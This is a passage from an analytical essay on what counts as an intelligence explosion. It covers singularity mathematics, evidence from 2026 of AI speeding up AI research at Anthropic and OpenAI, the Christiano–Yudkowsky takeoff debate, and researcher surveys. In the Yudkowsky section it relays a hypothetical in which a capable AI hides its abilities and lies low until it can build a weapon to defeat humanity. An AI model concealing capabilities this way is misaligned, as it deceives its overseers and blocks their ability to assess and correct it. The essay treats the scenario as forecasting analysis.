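Both quantities exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates, but they usually imply different rates of acceleration. In a toy model by Eth and Davidson, AI researchers write papers that make it possible to run more AI researchers on the same chips. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and each later one takes 50% more papers than the last. Because the workforce doubles each time, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5, 1.125 and so on, for a total that approaches 8 months. The returns to research effort in this model are about 1.7, but the exponent is only about 1.4. Using 1.7 as the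 exponent in Ord's equation would predict a singularity after about five months instead of eight. The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues use are also returns to research effort, so they too must be converted to exponents before being used in Ord's equation.

### How soon the curve reaches infinity

If A starts at 1, the equation with constant r reaches infinity at

t* = 1 ÷ (k × (r − 1))

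and k is simply the growth rate at the start. An initial rate of 69% a year, compounded continuously, would double A every year if it never rose.

| r | Date of infinity if growth starts at 69% a year | Date of infinity if growth starts at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 144 years | 10,000 years |
| 1.2 | 7.2 years | 500 years |
| 2 | 1.4 years | 100 years |

With r = 1.2 and the faster start, A is about 370 after five years, compared with 32 under steady doubling. After seven years it is about 44 million, and it reaches infinity less than three months later. With the same r and the slower start, A has grown 32-fold after 250 years and is still growing at only 2% a year. Its growth rate doesn't reach 3% a year, roughly the recent rate for the world economy, until year 333. Cunningham and colleagues' definition counts both cases as intelligence explosions because it requires a finite date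 but doesn't limit how far off that date can be.

The date of the singularity can also depend heavily on how much people spend on AI. In the model that Sandberg attributes to Solomonoff, AI adds to the effective number of computer scientists, and their work makes computing power cheaper at an increasing rate. The singularity comes roughly 4.5, 11 or 21 years after machines reach near-human ability, depending on the level of spending, and the highest level is 100 times the lowest.

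When r is close to 1, nobody could tell from the data which side of the threshold it was on. Suppose three versions of A start at 1 with a growth rate of 69% a year, and r is 0.99, 1 and 1.01. After ten years, they have reached about 810, 1,024 and 1,320. Only the third reaches infinity in finite time, but measurement error in any real index of AI progress could easily hide the difference between them. Ord also points out that a singularity depends on the whole curve, including the part that hasn't happened yet. An elasticity above 1 over some stretch is evidence that an explosion is under way, but it can't confirm one without strong assumptions about what follows.

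### Why a fixed generation time rules out a singularity

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each gain immediately helped to produce the next. Real feedback loops take time to complete each cycle. If a microphone picks up its own sound from a loudspeaker 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to travel between them. With AI, a step might be the design and training of a new model, which can take months. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time.

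Suppose each new model takes three months to develop and its score is the square of its predecessor's. If the first model scores 10, the next three score 100, 10,000 and 100 million. After ten years and 40 generations, the score has more than a trillion digits. It is still finite, and will be after any number of years, because only finitely many generations fit into that time and each adds a finite amount. A fixed generation time therefore rules out a singularity, however large the gains, and so does any minimum generation time, even one second.

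A shrinking doubling time does not always mean that growth reaches infinity in finite time. The model reached infinity at 24 months when each doubling took half as long as the last. In this example, the average doubling time halves only once per generation, from about four weeks to two weeks to one. Each generation contains twice as many doublings as the one before, so it still lasts three months.

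If each generation takes half as long as the last (12 months, then 6, then 3) and adds just one point to the score, infinitely many generations fit into 24 months, so the score reaches infinity by then. If the nth generation instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on), the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity, even if the gains are enormous. Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum and the gains do not shrink so fast that the score stays below some ceiling, as it did for the machines that never reached 200.

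Eth and Davidson suggest that generation times could fall if companies used part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training efficiency improved 30-fold, a company could cut a two-month training run to 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for making the model larger. Repeating this often enough would bring training times close to zero. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that they can get arbitrarily close. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software it uses to run its tools. But that software is a small part of what makes AI good at research, and the gains would probably run out quickly without changes to the model itself. Ord's doubt seems justified for growth that reaches infinity, which would require an endless series of cuts. But a few large cuts could still make progress very fast, which is all the argument for a software explosion requires.

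Once generation time enters the picture, super-exponential growth without a singularity stops being a curiosity and becomes what one should expect by default. The definition then excludes some very fast curves:

| Curve | Time to grow a thousandfold | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2, starting at 69% a year | 5.4 years | After 7.2 years |
| r = 1.2, starting at 1% a year | 374 years | After 500 years |
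| A log A, starting at 69% a year | 2.4 years | Never |
| Score squares every three months, from 10 | 6 months | Never |
| Tenfold growth each month for five months, then the old pace | 3 months | Never |

The last row is the five-month software burst from the comparison of earlier definitions. It fails the test because its improvements run out, while a curve that takes almost four centuries for its first thousandfold gain passes.

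### What the curve measures

A singularity in A may not be a singularity in intelligence. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, every AI researcher writes one paper a month forever. The researchers never get cleverer, but the same chips run more of them. This is what Ord means by an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". He regards such models as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But he thinks nobody using them has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion.

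Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson try to include quality. They count an improvement in capability as a doubling of software if it raises AI's output of mental work as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This assumes that enough extra copies can match any gain in quality. If Yudkowsky is right that no number of chimpanzees could match a person, some gains in quality have no equivalent in extra copies.

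Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of the problem by tracking capabilities separately from efficiency. Their definition of an explosion applies to capabilities, which can level off while efficiency keeps rising. In an extreme case they describe, better algorithms help only when there is enough computing power to use them. With 1,000 units of computing power, capability rises along with A until A reaches 1,000, and then stays where it is however good the algorithms become. (They add that AI working with a fixed stock of chips might learn to find algorithms that suit it.)

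They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad ones that matter across the economy. The core loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI progress could accelerate in mathematics and coding while remaining slow in messier work. "AI capabilities go to infinity" could therefore be true of narrow capabilities but false of broad ones.

Some measures can even reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. An AI that gets one task in 100 wrong completes 100 tasks, on average, for each failure. At one error in 1,000, it completes 1,000. If its accuracy reaches 100%, the figure becomes infinite. Ord sees a similar problem in the time horizon, a popular measure by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect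 reliability on the kinds of computer task in the test, but such an AI might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

For measures that have no built-in maximum, though, a singularity is a more objective feature than super-exponential growth. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the same programs have improved exponentially. Likewise, if A grows at a rate proportional to A log A, its growth is super-exponential, but the logarithm of A grows only exponentially. There may be no fact about which scale is the right one for intelligence. A singularity remains when we switch to a logarithmic scale, because if a quantity passes every finite level by a certain date, its logarithm does too. This is an advantage of defining an explosion by a singularity rather than by doubling times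 or growth rates.

### Whether infinity is a sensible test

The obvious objection is that no physical process reaches infinity. Sandberg quotes economists who follow Robert Solow in ruling out any model in which knowledge becomes infinite in finite time, or in which it starts from zero at a particular date in the past. In an equation like Ord's, every exponent above 1 produces the first result and every exponent below 1 produces the second, so only exponential growth is left.

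This argument proves too much, since by the same reasoning no one could use an exponent of 0.5 to describe ten years of research. Sandberg and Ord both reply that a model needs to fit only for a while. For example, an animal population with plenty of food grows exponentially until crowding slows it, so an exponential models the early stage well even though no population grows forever.

This is a good defence of the models, but not of the definition as Cunningham and colleagues word it. Capabilities will never reach infinity, so a definition that requires them to do so rules out an explosion, however quickly AI surpasses people. The natural fix is to define an explosion as capabilities following, over some range, a curve that would reach infinity if it continued. That definition would have to specify how long the range must be, and the curves with r equal to 0.99 and 1.01 show that ten years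 of data might do little to establish whether capabilities are following such a curve.

World population fitted a hyperbola well until about 1970. Hanson looked instead at estimates of world economic output over two million years. According to Sandberg, he found that three successive exponentials fitted the data well, for hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. A hyperbola fitted less well. On Hanson's account, the growth rate rose abruptly between eras and stayed roughly constant within them, so the long-run record can look hyperbolic even though growth within each era was exponential.

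Ord considers a similar path quite plausible for AI. Progress first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over and generation times fall, growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, and eventually levels off. On the repaired definition, only the super-exponential stage could count as an explosion. The explosion would end when the growth rate stopped rising, even though AI would then be improving more rapidly than ever before.

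## Whether an intelligence explosion had begun by late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave researchers from METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measure, 11 weeks with its internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up AI development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, concluded that the company had made about two years of progress in one year, mostly because of AI.

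This may be the start of an intelligence explosion, but that conclusion depends on several claims that need separate evidence. AI might help with research without making progress any faster, or progress might be faster for some other reason. Even if AI caused the speed-up, it might fade once staff and computing power stopped growing.

### How much of the research AI does

At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to figures that Chan and colleagues collected. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. The code figure measures volume, and AI may be writing the easier parts. The supervision figure is more relevant, although it depends on how the company divides its research into pieces.

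Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues disagree with, put this figure into several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. This result assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI writes two lines where a person would have written one, the real increase in code is fourfold.

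OpenAI's numbers are more modest. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The company also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive.

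Controlled experiments, which ought to settle the matter, have become hard to run. In METR's first randomised trial, AI made experienced programmers slower. When METR (2026) repeated the trial, the sample tended to miss the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, as well as some of the keenest AI users. METR therefore thinks its later estimate of how much AI helps is probably a lower bound.

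So nobody has a precise figure for how much AI helps, but there is little room left to doubt that it helps a lot.

### Whether progress became faster

METR's main public evidence is a graph of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones. The scores use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Since October 2025 they had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to an extract in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR was less certain overall and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

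Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The estimate also depends on including unreleased models. With public models alone, one could read the graph as a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with the same slope before and after. METR rejected that reading, but dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted the graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also matched the points well.

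METR's finding applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the journalists Chan and Huamani report METR's further caveat that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was.

In a METR update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the time horizons of public models were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. This is extremely fast, but growth with a constant doubling time is ordinary exponential growth. An earlier version of METR's time horizon plot had given a doubling time of about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*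 (2026), so any acceleration was slight.

The same update also covered work that is harder to grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ramez Naam thinks benchmarks overstate AI's ability even on ordinary research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares benchmark results with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google and finds that the gap is widening. For example, the success rate at OpenAI was 46% on tasks of two to four hours. Agents there succeed half the time on tasks of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure for the same measure.

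Of all the data, OpenAI's pretraining loss shows the steepest acceleration. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the newest models less than 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores of 13 OpenAI models on some of the company's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A drop like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the old rate and about six months at the new one.

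This does not mean that AI was progressing seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after the pretraining stage. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. AI therefore progressed rapidly by other means during the slow years in the graph. The test set is also small, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

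Progress at Anthropic probably sped up on tasks with clear answers, perhaps by a factor of two. The case for a comparable speed-up across the industry, or on tasks with less clear answers, is much weaker.

### Whether AI caused the speed-up

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, the simplest reading is that AI supplies about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and that progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025.

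Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this figure, but METR said publicly it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. METR also considered a hiring spree, new data and a research breakthrough. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that any of these might have started the speed-up, but that they can't explain why it lasted.

That argument does not rule out one rival explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that includes a comment on METR's findings, observes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic showed no such break until late 2025. Its speed-up may be the same one, caused by large-scale training on reasoning, a year later. Epoch AI found the earlier acceleration on three of four measures, and it seems to have come from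 reasoning models. OpenAI's faster pace lasted, and coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused it. A lasting speed-up is therefore poor evidence that AI is doing the research. The rival explanation would also explain the drop to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, since their progress had already sped up before October 2025.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, offers an argument on the other side. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubled pace to the help that researchers would need:

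1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary speed-up is higher still, perhaps ten times.

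Anthropic's staff told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The closeness to Cotra's figure of ten is suggestive, but Cotra's figure could easily be much higher or lower. The 12 comes from informal polls on the company's messaging system, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If the true figure were closer to the 1.7 implied by the survey at OpenAI, working backward through the second step would imply that AI was making algorithms improve only about 1.3 times as fast.

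The sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss has a weaker connection to AI. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once. That would produce a sharp bend in the graph without a feedback loop.

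Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply, in which he defends the redactions by saying the details would help competitors go faster too. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement for the 80% figure. AI very probably caused some of the acceleration, but it is still hard to say from the public evidence whether it caused most of it.

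### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

Nothing that happened in 2026 directly tested self-sustaining acceleration, because outside inputs did not stay fixed. Anthropic's training compute and workforce were both still growing.

Cotra's third step also shows how a speed-up that AI caused could fade. If ideas are being used up at twice the old rate, a constant tenfold boost to labour will not sustain the faster pace. The boost has to keep growing, so the next model must speed researchers up further, by enough to offset the depletion of ideas.

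Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how much is enough, using the condition on elasticities from their model. Their rough calibration goes as follows:

- Algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year while research inputs such as staff and experimental computing power have also roughly tripled. Doubling research effort therefore buys about one doubling of efficiency.
- A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
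- For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to produce another doubling of research effort. This comes to about 15% for each point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research at least 15% more productive.

The estimate of the actual gain comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. That is below the threshold, even though the fourfold figure is almost certainly too high.

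The 9% is an average over a period in which the gain per point was probably rising. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5, for instance, did far more for researchers than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. METR's later figures allow a rough update. A twelvefold gain over 16 points would land almost exactly on the threshold, but the internal models behind the twelvefold reports are better than Opus 4.8, which spreads the gain over more points and puts the average below 15% again. What matters now, though, is the most recent gain. Staff had reported about half as much benefit from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. For that doubling to reach 15% a point, it would have to fit into about 4.5 points. At 29 points a year, the slope that dprkay uses for METR's graph, this is about eight weeks. So the loop would still have been too weak, but no longer by a wide margin. (This takes the self-reports at face value and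 assumes that Anthropic's index uses about the same scale as Epoch's.)

The threshold is also uncertain. Estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency range from about threefold to tenfold, depending partly on how much of the development process they cover. If efficiency grew tenfold a year with the same research inputs, the threshold would drop to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would already exceed it. But inputs may have grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total inputs were growing tenfold a year and efficiency only threefold, the threshold would be about 32%.

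Naam thinks the shortfall is much larger. In a September 2026 essay in *Noahpinion*, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, he estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with about 1.7 times based on the figures from Cunningham and colleagues.

The size of the productivity gain is enough to explain this difference. If AI had made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, instead of four times, the gain would be about 2% to 3% a point, and the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, which is Naam's range. With the 1.7-fold gain from OpenAI's survey, the loop would have to be just under 5 times stronger. Cunningham and colleagues chose a generous fourfold gain to see whether even that would be enough, so their shortfall of 1.7 times is closer to the smallest plausible one than to a best guess. Given how far self-reports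 and measured work have diverged, a figure nearer to Naam's seems more likely for most of the period, though perhaps not for Anthropic's latest internal models.

METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration in the next 12 months, but said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new information came in. Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR's finding is some reason to expect the loop to get stronger, but it doesn't show that the loop is already strong enough.

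### Applying the definitions

If the broad definition is read loosely, so that exponential growth counts, an intelligence explosion is clearly under way, as Tyler claimed long before any of these measurements. The strict reading requires technology as a whole to keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, so whatever was happening inside the AI companies had not yet reached most other firms.

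The gradual speed-up counts against the narrow usage. If METR is right, anything that happens next at Anthropic will follow at least a year of visible acceleration at one of the best-funded AI companies. An explosion there could no longer begin without earlier acceleration or with few resources, even if it took only a week. Someone who holds the narrow definition would have to look for an explosion in a small project elsewhere.

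Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of advances in months or less. Taken literally, that definition is nearly met by METR's estimate. Two years of progress takes 12.6 months at 1.9 times the old pace, and less than nine months at 2.8 times, the top of the confidence interval. But Chan and colleagues also require the acceleration to be dramatic, and they wrote in September that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed to trigger an explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching it.

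Anthropic's safety policy sets a similar but lower threshold of "dramatically accelerated" progress, meaning a pace twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The policy doesn't require the acceleration to be self-sustaining, so Anthropic could be right to act on the policy even if no explosion has begun.

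MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of a trigger point is the automation of half the labour of machine learning researchers. Anthropic's figure of 26% in August is about halfway there, if work that AI completes under high-level supervision counts as automated. The figure was 1% five months earlier, so the verdict that this point has not been reached is the one most likely to be out of date already.

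Definitions that depend on the outcome, such as Chalmers's, can't give an answer yet.

| Definition | Verdict for late 2026 | Measurement that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad usage, loose reading | Met | AI progress slowing to less than exponential growth |
| Broad usage, strict reading | Not met | Several years of rising productivity growth across the economy |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of a trigger point | Not met in August | AI doing more than half the work of machine learning researchers |
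| Good | Not met | A machine that surpasses everyone at all intellectual work and designs a better one |
| Narrow usage | Not met | A small project's AI improving itself from unimpressive to superhuman within months |
| Yudkowsky | Not met | An AI's improvements continuing to multiply after people stop contributing |
| Chalmers, and Muehlhauser and Salamon | Undetermined | AI reaching superintelligence, or stalling short of it |
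| Davidson and colleagues | Undetermined | An agreed speed that counts as "very fast", and better evidence of how much of the speed-up AI caused |
| Chan and colleagues | Not met | A pace well above twice the old one, with evidence that AI was driving it |
| Favaro and Clark's "recursive self-improvement" | Not met | An AI designing and training its successor with no human help |
| Cunningham and colleagues' "self-sustaining acceleration" | Undetermined, but probably not met | The gain in research productivity from each new model, alongside the growth of algorithms and research inputs |
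| Cunningham and colleagues' "intelligence explosion" | Not met | None, because no measurement could show infinite capabilities |
| The same, if following such a curve for a while is enough | Undetermined | A total elasticity that stays above 1 over an agreed range |

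## How the definition changes a forecast

In his 2018 blog post *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano calls an intelligence explosion very likely but also predicts a slow takeoff. These forecasts are compatible under his definitions, though they would conflict if an intelligence explosion had to happen within days. By a slow takeoff, he means that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

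Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate. Here are two invented paths for annual world growth that end in the same place:

| Year | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3% | 3% |
| 2031 | 19% | 3% |
| 2032 | 19% | 3% |
| 2033 | 19% | 10% |
| 2034 | 19% | 30% |
| 2035 | 100% | 100% |

Path A is a slow takeoff because output doubles between the start of 2031 and the end of 2034, before it first doubles in a single year. Path B is a fast takeoff because output grows by only 52% over those four years. People on path B would still have two years of extraordinary growth as a warning.

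AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, compares Christiano's test with Bostrom's categories, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Path A goes from ordinary growth to annual doubling in four years, which is closer to Bostrom's "moderate". Two people could therefore expect the same future but disagree about whether takeoff will be slow.

### Why "very likely" and "slow" are consistent

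Christiano thinks it "very likely" that AI that helps to develop better AI will lead to runaway growth. His other prediction, "slow", is about the state of the world just before AI becomes extremely powerful.

He argues that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would change the world almost as much. AI that is mediocre at improving AI should therefore arrive before AI that is great at it, and should already be speeding up growth. In the fast takeoff he argues against, growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between.

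Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), a summary of his dispute with Yudkowsky.

Christiano also wrote that a slower takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky objected that this is true only if one counts back from the arrival of superintelligence, and that this date isn't fixed. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects to come later, as measured from the present. Like "slow", "sooner" means little unless the writer says what point it is measured from.

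### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky agrees that an explosion is likely but expects no four-year doubling beforehand. He thinks growth will look ordinary until AI is powerful enough to end the world, and then the figures will stop mattering. Two of the reasons that Alexander reports have little to do with how AI improves:

- Regulation could keep useful AI out of the economy. Self-driving cars might work years before the end, but if governments take longer than that to allow them, they add almost nothing to output.
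- A capable AI might hide what it can do. Suppose its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it needs 800 to build a weapon that would defeat humanity. Its best plan is to lie low for a year, during which growth is lower than its abilities would allow.

Either could produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's test even if AI improved as smoothly as he expects. The probability a forecaster gives to the four-year doubling therefore depends partly on what they expect regulators to do, and a forecast about the technology alone would need a measure other than output.

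Yudkowsky also doubts that the technology will have smooth effects. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though nobody is measuring it. The year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed.

Yudkowsky relies most on the example of human evolution. The step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes could still make a huge difference to those abilities. He argues that AI companies are trying to make their products useful, so they would have made such changes already. Alexander compares chimpanzees to a company that designs brilliant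 products for years but forgets to hire anyone to sell them. Its sales would soar as soon as it hired salespeople, but few companies make that mistake.

Christiano has the stronger argument, at least for abilities that companies can measure and sell. Yudkowsky answers that developers can't use optimisation to reach a general ability they haven't yet found. The example is still some evidence that such abilities exist, but it is little evidence of how long AI would spend just short of them.

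Christiano and Yudkowsky would both say that there will probably be an intelligence explosion, so a poll that asked only about that would show them agreeing. But Christiano would also say that the world economy will probably double over four years first, while Yudkowsky would say that it almost certainly won't.

### What the surveys of AI researchers asked

The largest body of forecasts comes from three surveys of machine-learning researchers, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey. Its 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those contacted, had published at one or more of six leading venues. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, and about 300 saw each of the three questions on an intelligence explosion.

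The first question about an intelligence explosion in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) presents an argument that "some people" have made. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. This loop could, in under five years, make technology advance more than ten times as fast. Respondents then answer the question "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

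In the second question, respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They estimate how likely it is that technological improvement will then speed up dramatically, for example by a factor of ten, within two years and within thirty. The third question has the same assumption and is about AI that is vastly better than people at all professions.

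The answers hardly moved in seven years:

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument broadly correct, median answer | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Share of respondents who answered "about even" or higher | 51% | 54% | 53% |
| Dramatic speed-up within 2 years, median | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatic speed-up within 30 years, median | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Vastly better AI within 2 years, median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
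| Vastly better AI within 30 years, median | 50% | 60% | 60% |

A journalist could use this table to report that AI researchers think an intelligence explosion is about as likely as not, that they give it a 20% chance, or that they give it an 80% chance, and each claim would be accurate about some row.

The first question is the only one that presents the argument for an intelligence explosion, and its answers are the hardest to interpret as forecasts. The argument begins with "if" and ends with "could", so someone who thinks AI will never do most research can still find it correct and answer 90%. So can someone who thinks a tenfold speed-up is possible but unlikely. Conversely, a respondent might expect enormous acceleration but reject the argument because they expect the acceleration to take eight years instead of five.

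Answers also varied widely around the averages. In 2016, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 12% of respondents called the argument quite likely to be correct and 26% quite unlikely. In 2023 the figures were 9% and 23%. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* correctly reports that the median respondent thought there was an "about even chance" that the argument is right, but not everyone in the field thinks the odds are even.

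The second question is about an event. A lasting tenfold speed-up would fit a century of progress into a decade, which is close to the subject of MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper. AI has to cause the speed-up, but no feedback loop is necessary, so a billion AI scientists that never improved themselves would be enough.

Like Chalmers's definition, the third depends only on where AI ends up. But in the survey, "vastly better" means vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. AI that did every job exactly as well as a person for a thousandth of the wage would therefore qualify, although it would fall far short of superintelligence.

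None of the survey questions covers whether one project would pull ahead of the rest or whether growth would be gradual beforehand, so the surveys don't show how many researchers believe in a narrow intelligence explosion. Path A is a slow takeoff, yet its growth rate rises from 3% to 100% in four years. If technological progress sped up in proportion, it would be more than fast enough for the survey's argument.

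### Sixty-nine years between tasks and occupations

The second and third questions ask about the period after AI can do every task, so dating the explosion also requires a date for that milestone. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2047. Other respondents to the survey were asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

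Occupations consist of tasks, so the forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations should be close together. Grace and colleagues found gaps of more than sixty years in all three surveys and don't know why. Respondents who got the occupations question had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made automation seem harder. Some may also have imagined employers replacing people, although they were told to consider only what was feasible.

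Even the form of the answer affected the forecast. Half the respondents named the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined answer reached 50% at 34 years. In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by almost six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

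Effects this large make the stability of the answers in the table less impressive. The expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, while the answers about what would follow stayed about the same. Researchers may have a settled view of what would follow, or people may tend to write 20% and 80% when they think something is unlikely soon but likely eventually. All the answers are also now at least three years old and long predate METR's evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic.

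### Twenty-five interviews, one definition in two wordings

Interviews let people explain what they mean, which a survey box doesn't. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They found seven through papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including some from a training programme in AI safety. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

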